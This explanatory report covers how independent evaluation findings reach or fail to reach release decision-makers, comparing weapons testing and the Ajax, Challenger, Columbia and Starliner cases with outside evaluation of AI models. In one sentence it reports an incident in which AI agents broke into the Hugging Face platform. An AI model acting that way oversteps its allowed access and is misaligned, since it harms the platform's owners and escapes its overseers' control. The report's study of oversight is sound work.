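# How independent evaluation findings reach, or fail to reach, the people who decide on military and AI releases

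## What an independent evaluation is and who decides on release

An independent evaluation is a technical assessment of a system by people who do not answer to those building, buying or selling it. Armed forces have long relied on such assessments before fielding a weapon. A test unit drives the vehicle or fires the missile in conditions similar to war and records the results. Companies that build large AI models now invite outsiders to test them before public release. Governments test models too, through bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

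The tester almost never makes the release decision, which is the choice to field, buy or release a system, or to stop it. The person or body with authority to make that choice is the decision-maker. Release decisions cover a company's use of a new model among its own staff as well as a public launch, because the model leaves its testing setting in both cases. Findings pass to the decision-maker through a reporting line, the chain of people between the test and the decision. What happens along that line can prevent a correct finding from changing anything.

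### What makes an evaluation independent

An evaluation's independence is a matter of degree and depends on at least five things that can vary separately: who pays for it, whom the evaluator reports to, what the evaluator has access to, who chooses the questions, and who may publish the findings.

A familiar worry about evaluators' independence is how they are paid. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, recommends compulsory disclosure of financial ties and standard terms of engagement, so that a company cannot shop around for a friendly auditor. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an association of evaluation groups called the AI Evaluator Forum, has a more specific rule that evaluators should accept no payment that depends on what they find. This would allow a flat fee but not a bonus for a clean result.

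The second feature is whom the findings are for. When OpenAI named four outside assessors in November 2026, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* noted that the "primary audience" for one of them, Goodfire, would be OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish. Such work can improve a model considerably without its findings reaching the people who decide on the model's release.

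Access ranges from typing questions into a model and reading its replies to examining its internal workings and the company's records. An evaluator needs control of both access and the choice of questions, because either is worth little alone. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates authority over a test's design from authority over the computers, data, money and model access the test needs. In a 2025 joint exercise of national AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no document shows Kenya running a model. Across twelve African evaluation projects, Adan and colleagues found that control of the design without control of the resources never gave more than partial independence. The sample is small, but the mechanism is clear, because anyone who controls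 access to the model can end the test by withdrawing it.

An evaluator's publication rights can also be set separately from its access. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is setting up three tiers of outside evaluator, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The upper two tiers have similar publication rights but different levels of access.

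Two real arrangements show that an evaluation can have some of the features without the others. The first is the operational test of a major American weapon, which is done under realistic conditions with the kind of people who will use the weapon. A history by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, and PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, an unofficial summary of the statute, describe its terms. The second is a six-week pilot at OpenAI by the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, which published the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

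| | US operational test | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The weapon programme, from its own funds | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Who receives the findings | The chief of staff of the armed service | OpenAI and the public; a board oversight committee gets the unredacted version |
| Access | The weapon itself, with typical users | Selected models and internal tests; OpenAI rules on any request for more |
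| Who chooses the questions | The service's test command plans the trials | The agreement fixes the subject, OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour; Transluce may use some of its own tools |
| Who may publish | The Pentagon, which has had to report results to Congress since a 1971 law | Transluce, subject to redactions that OpenAI may request; nothing on internal-only models |

The American tester spends the programme's money, so Transluce looks more independent on payment alone. But the programme cannot take away the tester's position, and contractor employees who worked on the weapon may not run its operational tests. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for each member of staff it sends and each extra document it wants to read. It has promised to report publicly which requests OpenAI declined, which is a safeguard, though a weaker one than being able to insist.

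The list of five leaves out the fear of losing future work. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a critique of the Forum's standard for evaluators, describes an invented evaluator who fears that anything short of a glowing report will lose him a job offer and his next invitation. That fear will remain even if the terms of his current contract are faultless. In its letter, the Forum tries to address part of this by asking for funding that evaluators can count on even after unflattering conclusions. A promise of future access is harder to write down, since the developer can always find another reason to choose someone else.

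### The two sequences of decisions

American weapon programmes move through gates. A gate is a point at which work may not proceed until a named person has approved it on stated evidence. The Congressional Research Service, in an older overview, lists three of them: Milestone A opens work on the technology, Milestone B opens engineering development, and Milestone C opens production. The official who lets a programme into its next phase has the title of milestone decision authority. In outline:

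1. Development test. The contractor and the programme office check the design against its specification. The programme manager decides what to fix.
2. Operational test. A service test command puts the weapon in the hands of ordinary users. Early trials begin before production, and their results inform the decision at Milestone C.
3. Limited production, or "low-rate initial production" in the official term. The milestone decision authority permits a small first batch. Some of that batch goes to the main operational test, so steps 2 and 3 overlap.
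4. Full production. The milestone decision authority decides again, with the main test results in hand.
5. Initial Operating Capability (IOC). The service that will use the weapon declares that a first usable quantity is ready for operations. It can do this before full production starts.

Britain's process is broadly similar, but the titles differ. An official called the Senior Responsible Owner (SRO) is personally accountable for the programme, and ministers decide on the largest commitments.

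The U.S. statute *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* bars a major weapon programme from going beyond low-rate production until it has completed its initial operational test. A weapon that completes the test with poor results still meets this condition, so someone has to judge the results.

For an AI model, nearly every decision sits inside one company:

1. Training. Research leaders and executives decide what to build and how much computing power to spend. The run produces a series of saved versions, or checkpoints.
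2. Internal use. Staff begin to work with the model, often long before the public can. Research or safety managers usually decide this.
3. Pre-deployment evaluation. Company teams test what the model can do and then whether the safeguards hold. Outside assessors may add to either stage, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), an industry account, describes it.
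4. Release. A senior executive or an internal committee decides, normally after rounds of fixing and retesting, and the company reports its test results in a document known as a system card.
5. Later updates. The developer changes the model, its tools or its safeguards. Whether a change triggers new tests depends largely on the developer's own policy.

Outsiders have tended to arrive late in the third step. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught the incident of summer 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in that conclusion, since OpenAI later chose it as one of four assessors. But the order of events supports the conclusion, because the company has already decided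 to use the finished model internally by the time an outsider tests it.

### Four failures in fifty trials

Suppose a test team finds that a system fails in 4 of 50 realistic trials. The system might be a sensor that should warn a vehicle crew about drones, or an AI agent that should use only the accounts its user has given it access to. The observed failure rate is 8 per cent, but with so few trials the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to about 19 per cent. The finding goes from the test team to the head of the test organisation, then to the manager of the programme or product, then to the staff who prepare the decision, and finally to the decision-maker.

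A finding may never exist because the evaluation ran too few trials to reveal the problem. If the budget or timetable allows only ten trials, a system with a true failure rate of 8 per cent has a 43 per cent chance of passing all of them (0.92^10). The team would then honestly report that it saw no problem, and the decision-maker would have no way of noticing what was missing. With fifty trials, the chance of seeing no failures falls below 2 per cent.

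The team may also run all fifty trials and write a report that does not reach the person deciding on release in time. The programme manager may hold it until the engineers have a fix, or send it to a committee that does not meet before the decision. Written warnings about the British Army's Ajax armoured vehicle failed to reach ministers. Publishing a finding is separate from delivering it to the decision-maker. OpenAI's board committee will receive Transluce's results on internal-only models, although the public will not. Conversely, the person deciding may never read a published finding.

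The third possibility, that the finding arrives weakened, is the hardest for the decision-maker to detect, because every sentence along the way may be true. "Failed in 4 of 50 realistic trials" becomes "succeeded in 92 per cent of trials", then "performed well, with some reliability issues", and then a green square on a chart. Suppose the requirement was 95 per cent success. A statistician could properly add that the data do not rule out a system that meets it, but they also do not rule out one that fails nearly one time in five. If only the first point goes into the summary, the decision-maker receives a much weaker finding than the team sent.

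Finally, the decision-maker may read "4 of 50", understand it and go ahead. In that case the finding informed the decision-maker but did not stop the system. There may be reasons to proceed that the evaluator, who measured the failure rate, did not measure. The old sensor may miss half of all drones, the crew may have a second warning system, or the decision-maker may restrict the agent to accounts where a mistake is easy to undo. A decision to proceed on these grounds may well be right, and it is a risk acceptance when a named person records it along with the known hazard. It is a poor decision if that person had no answer to the finding and went ahead only to meet a deadline.

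All four cases look the same from outside, because each time the system went into use with the flaw in it, but they need different remedies. More money for trials helps with the first case but not with a report sitting in a manager's inbox. If a team could afford only ten trials, guaranteed access to the people who decide on release won't help.

### Advice and authority

An evaluation office can have the authority to decide some matters and only advise on others. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a post that Congress created in 1983, prescribes how the Pentagon conducts operational tests and decides how many units of a major weapon to buy for them. The director is also the Secretary of Defense's principal adviser on test matters, but does not have the power to approve a weapon's production.

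Outside evaluators of AI models are mostly in the same position, but with less power. Transluce controls the text of its report, and it can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. This is escalation in the strict sense of passing a concern to a higher level because the current level cannot or should not settle it. The published terms do not give Transluce the power to delay a release.

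There is a case for not giving testers a veto. A tester with one would have to judge military need, cost and the danger of delay, which the trials did not assess, and everyone with a stake in the programme would try to win the tester over. The case against is that decision-makers can ignore advice without consequence. American law partly addresses both concerns by requiring a weapons programme to be tested before it can proceed, but not requiring the tester's consent.

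### Where an AI model differs from a weapon

A developer can change an AI model in weeks, whereas a vehicle that failed 4 trials in 50 this spring will be much the same next spring. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, therefore argue that a finding should apply only to the version, configuration and uses that the evaluator examined, and that an updated model needs a fresh review. This lets a developer reply that a finding concerns an old version and that the problem is gone, which a tank manufacturer can seldom do. The reply may be true, but unless someone independent has tested the new version, the evidence for it comes from the developer.

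It is also harder to judge whether a test is realistic for an AI model than for a vehicle on a test range. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told reporters for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to draw conclusions from results beyond the specific settings of the test. A decision-maker therefore has some reason to discount a result of "4 of 50", but the same doubt applies to a result of 0 in 50.

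The larger difference is who owns the system being tested. An army that tests a vehicle is the customer, and the manufacturer needs the sale. If the vehicle fails in the field, the organisation that approved it bears the consequences. An AI developer owns the model, decides whether to release it and earns the revenue. Kalkar and colleagues observe that the leading developers also largely control what outsiders assess, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. All five features of independence therefore depend on the developer being evaluated.

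According to Kalkar and colleagues, a California law of September 2026 lets organisations earn official designation as independent verifiers, but does not require any developer to use one. Illinois goes further and will require large frontier developers to undergo annual audits by independent third parties from 2028.

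## Why findings weaken as they move up an organisation

A finding can weaken on its way to the decision-maker even when nobody in the reporting line lies. Researchers in several fields have tried to explain why, and their explanations point to different remedies. These explanations can be checked fairly closely against the losses of NASA's space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, because official investigators questioned the people who had handled the warnings and published much of what those people had known.

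### Losses at each level

An organisation can lose most warnings even when each manager passes on most of those they receive. If a warning has to pass through n levels of management, and each level independently passes it on with probability p, it reaches the top with probability p^n. When p = 0.8, 64 per cent of warnings get through two levels, but only 33 per cent get through five.

An organisation can respond by shortening the reporting line or adding a second one. If a five-level route fails with probability 0.67, two independent routes of that length both fail with probability 0.67 × 0.67, so the warning gets through at least one of them 55 per cent of the time. It is more likely to get through a single route of two levels.

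The 55 per cent figure also depends on the two routes having nobody in common. If both pass through the same manager, that manager can block both by holding the warning back. Ten fully separate routes would deliver about 98 per cent of warnings, but ten routes that all pass through one manager would deliver at most the 80 per cent that the manager passes on. If the manager has already concluded that this kind of warning is not serious, almost none will get through. Even managers who never meet can all hold back the same warning if they share a mistaken belief about what is harmless.

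This arithmetic covers only whether a warning arrives. Most findings also change on the way, usually in ways that suit the people who pass them on.

### Messengers with a stake

"Strategic Information Transmission" (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) models advice from someone who knows more than the decision-maker and wants something slightly different. In its simplest version, a programme's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the programme manager knows it. The decision-maker wants to give the programme support equal to its quality, and the manager wants that amount plus a bias, b. Each loses the square of the gap between the support given and the support they wanted. The manager can report anything without penalty, and the decision-maker cannot check.

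If b = 0.1 and the manager overstates quality by 0.1, the decision-maker will subtract 0.1. A manager who expects this will add 0.2 instead, the decision-maker will then subtract 0.2, and precise numbers soon become uninformative. Crawford and Sobel proved that the manager can credibly report only which of a few bands the programme falls into.

With a bias of 0.1 there can be at most two bands, "poor" and "good", and the cutoff c between them is easy to find. On hearing "poor", the decision-maker assumes the average of that band, c/2. On hearing "good", the assumption is (1 + c)/2. A manager whose programme sits exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between the two reports, so the support that manager wants, c + 0.1, must lie halfway between them:

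c + 0.1 = c/2 + 1/4, which gives c = 0.3.

The manager therefore reports 70 per cent of programmes as good, including most of the mediocre ones. A programme at 0.35 and one at 0.95 get the same report and the same support, 0.65. The decision-maker knows about the bias and can correct for it on average, but cannot tell the two programmes apart. The manager of the excellent programme loses too, because no other report would be more believable.

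The cutoff is 1/2 − 2b, where b is the manager's bias. It reaches zero at a bias of 0.25, and at or above that level the manager can convey nothing credible. A bias of 0.05 allows three bands, about as much detail as the kind of traffic-light chart officials used for the British Army's Ajax vehicle.

Even the two-band report removes 63 per cent of the decision-maker's uncertainty, measured as variance. The decision-maker would learn more if they could check the raw results, or if the manager were penalised for a false report. In this model, an independent evaluator is a messenger with a smaller bias than the programme manager. That advantage disappears if the evaluator's report reaches the decision-maker only in the manager's words.

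### Totals that nobody adds up

An unbiased summary can still mislead. Suppose a system has ten known hazards, and for each of them a manager has accepted a 5 per cent chance that it will occur. If the hazards are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. Each acceptance may have been reasonable, and "ten hazards, all within limits" is accurate, but a decision-maker who reads it is unlikely to infer a combined risk of 40 per cent. If instead a single cause would set off all ten hazards together, the chance that any occurs is only 5 per cent.

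According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the space shuttle programme tracked 5,396 hazards and had granted waivers for 3,233 items whose failure would destroy the orbiter and kill the crew. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review. If, for illustration, each waived item had a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on a given flight, independently of the others, the chance of losing the shuttle would be about 3 per cent per flight. The Board found that no office or person in programme management had the job of assessing the combined risk. From 2001 the programme no longer required Boeing, which did the hazard analysis, to examine how the parts of the shuttle might interact.

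### Reluctance and habit

People also dislike delivering bad news, even when they have no stake in it. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser gave participants either good or bad news for a stranger. Those with bad news were less willing to say what it was. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, for keeping "mum about undesirable messages". The effect of a small reluctance compounds over several levels. If each of five managers in a chain passes on good news with probability 0.9 and bad news with probability 0.7, then 59 per cent of the good news reaches the top and 17 per cent of the bad. If there were equal amounts of each at the start, 78 per cent of the news that reaches the top is good.

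The sociologist Diane Vaughan thought that psychology and pressure explained too little of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a US patient-safety site's summary of her 1996 book, she looked beyond the common belief that managers overrode the warnings to keep to the launch schedule. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* explains her idea of "structural secrecy", now a standard term, as the failure of information to cross the layers of an organisation. This can happen without anyone hiding anything, because specialists know their own part of the work and their superiors know what reaches them through the procedures.

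Her other term, the "normalization of deviance", describes how people gradually come to treat an anomaly as normal. A part that should not burn at all burns slightly, the flight lands safely, and engineers start to accept slight burns. A somewhat larger burn then seems minor compared with past flights, even though it is far outside the design. Extra reporting routes cannot correct this, because by then nobody thinks there is anything to warn about.

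### The Challenger teleconference

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, answered to project managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Those managers ranked below Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme from Houston, and Jesse Moore, the associate administrator at headquarters who headed the final readiness review.

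Hot gas had damaged O-rings on several flights before January 1986. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) found that Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, had placed a constraint on further launches in 1985 and then waived it six times in a row. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint or the waivers. After the accident, Aldrich went back through the paperwork from earlier readiness reviews. One review gave figures for the erosion, a later one only referred back to the first, and the entries after that recorded only that erosion had occurred again and was not of concern. Marshall did not classify erosion as an anomaly, so it sent Aldrich's office no anomaly reports about it. This pattern closely fits Vaughan's account of normalization.

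On 27 January, forecasters predicted a temperature of about 26°F for the next morning's launch. The coldest O-rings on any previous flight had been at 53°F. Thiokol's engineers presented their concerns to Marshall by telephone and fax that evening, and the company's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. A senior Marshall engineer replied that he was appalled. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that they were not persuading the managers. The most senior Thiokol manager present then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company reversed its recommendation.

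The Commission's chronology makes it possible to follow the finding hour by hour.

| Time | Who spoke to whom | What the listeners heard about the O-rings |
|---|---|---|
| 8:45 p.m. | Thiokol's engineers to Marshall | Do not launch below 53°F |
| About 11 p.m. | Thiokol's managers to Marshall | Cold is a concern, the data are inconclusive, and Thiokol recommends launching |
| About 11:30 p.m. | Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to Aldrich | Nothing; they discussed the recovery ships and ice |
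| About 5 a.m. | Mulloy and Reinartz to William Lucas, Marshall's director | Some people at Thiokol had been worried, and the matter was resolved |
| About 9 a.m. | Meeting of the top two levels with project managers | Apparently nothing; they discussed ice on the launch pad |

Challenger broke apart shortly after launch and all seven people aboard died. Aldrich, Moore and the launch director each told the Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched that day if they had known all the facts.

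The layer calculation explains part of this. It predicts that a little is lost at each level, but here a single manager stopped the finding. Reinartz's deputy had suggested to him that they alert Aldrich and bring Lucas into the teleconference. Reinartz confirmed in testimony that he had decided not to take the matter to Aldrich's level. On paper, Lucas was a second route up from Marshall, but he too relied on Reinartz, along with Mulloy, for what he knew, and he regarded Aldrich as outside his reporting channel.

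Crawford and Sobel's model helps explain how Thiokol's internal disagreement was lost. Marshall needed a recommendation, which could only be for or against. Thiokol was deeply divided, but it sent the same signed fax it would have sent if it had been confident, and the fax reassured Lucas. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer, although the senior manager testified that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him. The model cannot explain why Marshall took the second recommendation at face value, since the people there had heard the first one and knew how Thiokol had come to change its mind.

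The engineers showed little sign of the MUM effect, since they delivered their bad news repeatedly. Nobody objected when Reinartz asked at the end whether anyone disagreed. Boisjoly said he stayed silent because he had already had his say and accepted that managers were entitled to decide against him, not because he was reluctant to speak.

### The Columbia foam assessment

Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The orbiter broke up on its return to Earth, and its crew of seven died.

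Foam had been coming loose since the early flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described an early case in which workers had to replace more than 300 of the orbiter's heat-protection tiles. In 1986 Aldrich cited a contractor's concern about foam to the Rogers Commission as an example of how well the shuttle programme managed risk. By 2003 managers regarded foam strikes as a maintenance problem. They did not discuss a recent strike at Columbia's readiness review, although the manager who chaired the mission team later called the earlier argument for continuing to fly after that strike "lousy".

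The Board's chapter *History As Cause* (2003) attributes both accidents to the normalization of deviance. Vaughan largely wrote that chapter, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, so its agreement with her theory is weaker support than it appears. The flight records are better evidence. They show that foam came off the tank's left bipod ramp on about a tenth of the flights for which there was visible evidence, and that shuttle flights continued.

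The day after Columbia's launch, photographic analysts already wanted pictures of the wing from orbit, according to Spaceflight Now, while senior managers were less worried. Managers turned down a request for pictures from the engineers assessing the damage, who had to rely on a computer model called Crater instead. One of the slides presenting their results was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", which a busy reader would take as reassurance. Its last line gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, against 3 cubic inches in the tests behind the model. By that estimate, the foam was 640 times larger than anything the model had been checked against (the true figure turned out to be about 400 times).

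The Columbia Accident Investigation Board printed an analysis of the slide by the information designer Edward Tufte, who suggested "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" as a more accurate title. He also counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly" on the slide, with meanings ranging from a barely detectable effect to damage that would kill everyone aboard. The engineers had already shortened their briefing to 40 minutes, and the mission's managers received it as a three-minute item.

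The Board's findings suggest that a better slide would not have saved Columbia. The Board found overwhelming evidence that programme leaders had settled on the maintenance explanation long before any analysis began, so a clearer title would have gone to people who expected to hear that there was no problem. Engineers at two NASA centres exchanged worried emails that never reached the mission's managers, and some worked after hours to simulate a landing with a damaged tyre instead of raising the matter through official channels.

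In both accidents, managers also reversed the burden of proof. Lund told the Rogers Commission that he and his colleagues had been trying to prove that the booster would fail, and couldn't. The Columbia engineers had to show that the wing was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. The burden of proof matters whenever the evidence is thin. In the earlier example, 4 failures in 50 trials could not settle whether the system met its requirement, so a decision-maker who required proof of safety would stop the system, while one who required proof of danger would let it through.

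### NASA's reforms and the Starliner flight

After the Challenger disaster, NASA set up a safety office at headquarters, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the head of that office had no direct authority over safety work in the programmes, which paid for their own safety staff. One official at the Johnson Space Center held four safety roles at different levels, so he had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. The Board recommended a separate technical authority funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule and the sole power to grant waivers.

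The Board cited the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit body that checks rockets for the US Air Force, as evidence that independence works. Launches it checked had failed 2.9 per cent of the time, against 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. This comparison is suggestive at best, since the two sets of launches may have involved different rockets and conditions.

NASA adopted much of the idea, though not all of it in the form the Board proposed. In 2003 it opened the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which runs its own tests and analyses for programmes across the agency and gets its core funding from outside them. The centre advises but does not make the decisions. NASA also added a formal dissent process to its management rules. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can either accept and support it or file a dissent. If they file, the two sides write down the facts they agree on and the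 points where they differ, and the document goes to the next level of management, with notice to the level above that. If this rule had applied in 1986, Reinartz could not have kept a formal dissent to himself, although the process starts only when somebody is willing to file one.

Boeing's Starliner capsule strained these arrangements. It carried two astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024, but several thrusters failed during the approach, and for a time the crew could not fully control the craft. The astronauts came home on a different spacecraft after 286 days. In February 2026 NASA released a 311-page investigation and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The administrator, Jared Isaacman, stressed that this did not mean the flight was as serious as the Challenger or Columbia disasters, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies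 Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026).

*Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (Spaceflight Now, 2026) describes how managers had approved flying with technical problems they did not fully understand. One employee told the investigators that if you did not favour the desired outcome, "your input was filtered out or dismissed". Another said, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed." This silence differs from the MUM effect, people's reluctance to deliver bad news, because the second employee had tried delivering it and had learned that it was pointless, which a new reporting form would not have changed.

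Isaacman blamed leadership more than hardware. More than 30 launch attempts had produced what he called "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue" (WLRN, *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission*, 2026). After the flight, NASA at first let the programme that oversaw Starliner investigate itself, a decision Isaacman called inconsistent with the agency's safety culture (Wattles, *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’*, 2026).

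Yet the reforms may not have failed altogether. While the capsule was docked, people argued, at times unprofessionally by Isaacman's account, over whether it was safe to bring the crew home in it. Doubts about the thrusters reached the people deciding and prevailed, and NASA brought the capsule back empty. The dissent process and the engineering centre don't deserve all the credit, because by then the thrusters had visibly failed. A dissent process has to work when the evidence is weaker and the pressure to fly is strong, as they were before the launch. The unnamed employees' remarks are good evidence that it did not work for everyone, though they don't show how many others spoke up and got a hearing. According to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026), NASA does not plan to put astronauts on Starliner again until 2028.

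### The case for filtering

Not every warning should go to the top. Reading the shuttle's 5,396 tracked hazards at five minutes each would take about 450 hours, or eleven working weeks. Most warnings turn out to be false alarms or problems that someone lower down can fix.

A filter can help a great deal if it separates serious warnings from the rest. Suppose staff raise 1,000 concerns in a year, 10 of them serious, and each level of management passes on 90 per cent of the serious ones and 10 per cent of the others. After two levels, about 18 concerns reach the top, and 8 of them are serious. Without any filter, a leader with time for 100 concerns would pick them more or less at random and could expect only one to be serious. The two levels lose about two of the ten serious concerns, but the leader sees about eight times as many as without them. The layer calculation leaves out this benefit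 because it covers only what the levels lose.

Mulloy defended himself before the Rogers Commission by saying that his project dealt with many problems that never went to Aldrich or Moore, and that this one had been resolved at his level. He also had some technical arguments. Gas had leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F, so cold was not the only cause, and Boisjoly admitted that he could not quantify his concern. A rule against launching below 53°F might have grounded the shuttle until April.

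Those arguments support rejecting the engineers' advice much better than they support keeping it from Aldrich, who could have weighed them himself. Filtering is useful when it separates strong warnings from weak ones, and a contractor's recommendation not to launch, made the night before, is about as strong as a warning gets, even if the contractor later withdraws it. Aldrich was also available that night. Mulloy and Reinartz spoke to him by telephone at about 11:30, and Mulloy used the call to warn him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes at sea.

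## How warnings about the Ajax armoured vehicle failed to reach ministers

Ajax is a family of tracked armoured vehicles that General Dynamics builds in Wales for the British Army. The Army ordered 589 of them in six versions, the best known of which is a turreted reconnaissance vehicle also called Ajax. People who worried about Ajax had months and several official routes to raise their concerns, whereas Thiokol's engineers had one evening to get their warning about Challenger to the top of NASA. Yet ministers did not learn how serious the programme's problems were until the winter of 2020–21. Inquiries followed, and the programme's leaders all changed. In November 2025, senior people wrongly reassured a minister about the vehicle's safety, and he declared it ready for operations. Within weeks, more than 30 soldiers had fallen ill on an exercise.

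The Defence Secretary had asked a barrister, Clive Sheldon KC, to find out how the ministry passed problems upwards. In *Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review*, Sheldon (2023) used interviews and thousands of pages of documents to reconstruct events from late 2018 to mid-2021. He examined only the ministry's side, not the manufacturer's, and identified people by job title.

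### The posts and bodies involved

| Post or body | Part in the programme |
|---|---|
| Senior Responsible Owner (SRO) | An Army post; the single point of accountability for the whole programme |
| Programme Director | Worked in the Army's programme team and reported to the SRO |
| Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S) | The ministry's procurement body; ran the project to buy the vehicles and dealt with General Dynamics |
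| Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) | Gave the DE&S project team expert technical advice |
| Capability Directorate | An Army branch under the Director Capability; it included a technical safety team and the trials unit |
| Armoured Trials and Development Unit (ATDU) | Tried out the vehicles with Army crews |
| Land Systems Safety Regulator | Part of the ministry's Defence Safety Authority |
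| Investment Approvals Committee | Received notes from the programme on its progress and timing |

The senior responsible owner (SRO) was accountable for a programme that other people largely ran. The holder of the post also had several other jobs, could not add staff and had very little influence over the equipment project. Sheldon found that Defence Equipment and Support discussed and settled significant matters within its own chain of command without the SRO's input.

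The two bodies best placed to find faults, Dstl and ATDU, were only partly independent. Dstl's experts did not build or buy the vehicle, but their client was the DE&S project team that was buying it. ATDU was part of the Army, which was the customer. Neither reported directly to ministers, whereas DOT&E reports directly to the US Secretary of Defense.

### How a 10 per cent chance became "achievable"

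General Dynamics won the contract to design the vehicles in 2010 and the contract to manufacture them in 2014, before it had finished the design work. Initial operating capability (IOC) was due in July 2020. By late 2017 design and production were out of step, and the Ministry of Defence and General Dynamics spent until May 2019 renegotiating the contract, a process they called Recast. Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S) then expected to reach IOC in September 2021. Officials nevertheless kept the July 2020 target and redefined IOC to require fewer and less capable vehicles. The senior responsible owner's note to the Investment Approvals Committee on the outcome of the talks did not make the new definition or the expected delay explicit.

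In July 2019 the Programme Director told the Senior Responsible Owner that the programme had only a 30 per cent chance of meeting even this easier version of initial operating capability on time, assuming extra resources. By September the estimate was 10 per cent. Reports to the ministry's head office meanwhile described the date as "challenging" but "achievable".

A 10 per cent chance can defensibly be called both "challenging" and "achievable", since it is unlikely but possible. But few readers would have guessed from those words that the programme would probably miss its date, and the same words would have suited a 60 per cent chance equally well. The Programme Director's estimate got no further than the SRO, who was more optimistic, and the reports did not mention their disagreement. Sheldon thought the Programme Director's view was more realistic. An SRO is entitled to reject a subordinate's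 estimate, but if the reports had included both, head office could have asked why they were so far apart.

Head office recognised the problem only after the programme had missed many milestones. In January 2020 the project manager at Defence Equipment and Support told the senior responsible owner and the Director Land Equipment that eight of the eleven critical milestones for 2019 were incomplete and that General Dynamics had delivered no vehicles. At the end of February, about seven months after the Programme Director's first warning, the ministry's finance director concluded that the programme could not meet initial operating capability on time under either definition.

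Officials then drew up a new schedule, with IOC in June 2021 for just 12 of the turreted vehicles, and became optimistic again. In their reports until April 2021, they rated overall confidence in the programme Amber/Red, the second-worst of five ratings, but rated IOC Green and the final delivery date in 2025 Amber/Green. Someone who mainly wanted to know when the Army would have its vehicles would have seen little to worry about in the ratings for those two dates. Officials also assured ministers that the Army's plans to use the vehicles on operations in 2023 and 2025 were "on track". In early 2021 the SRO called in the Infrastructure and Projects Authority, a government body that reviews large projects. It lowered the overall rating to Red, and by July nobody could confidently forecast a date for either milestone.

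The pandemic explains only part of this. Lockdowns made it harder for DE&S to tell whether the restrictions or something else had caused a delay, and moving meetings online removed the casual conversations in which people might have mentioned a worry. But the 30 and 10 per cent estimates were made in 2019, before the pandemic. Sheldon put more weight on the July 2020 date, which people in the programme treated as "immovable". There was a good strategic reason to want the vehicles by then, but the fixation on the date led staff to concentrate on the next milestone at the expense of later ones, and it influenced several decisions to continue vehicle trials despite safety concerns.

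### Eleven months from the crews to the minister

Dstl raised many technical and safety concerns with DE&S between 2018 and 2020 and was often dissatisfied with the response. DE&S discouraged its experts from taking technical concerns straight to the safety team in the Army's Capability Directorate, which did not receive Dstl's periodic reports. The safety team had some of the same concerns anyway. In September 2019 it briefed the Land Equipment Safety Officer on a range of hazards, but not yet on noise and vibration. It was uneasy about the plan to deal with the hazards through "limitations of use", which restrict how crews may operate a vehicle without changing the vehicle itself.

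That December, General Dynamics and the senior safety official at DE&S signed a safety case, the document that sets out why a system is safe enough to use. Unusually, they qualified it by writing that the evidence did not fully show that the vehicle was "Safe by Design", but that the limitations of use would make it "Safe to Operate".

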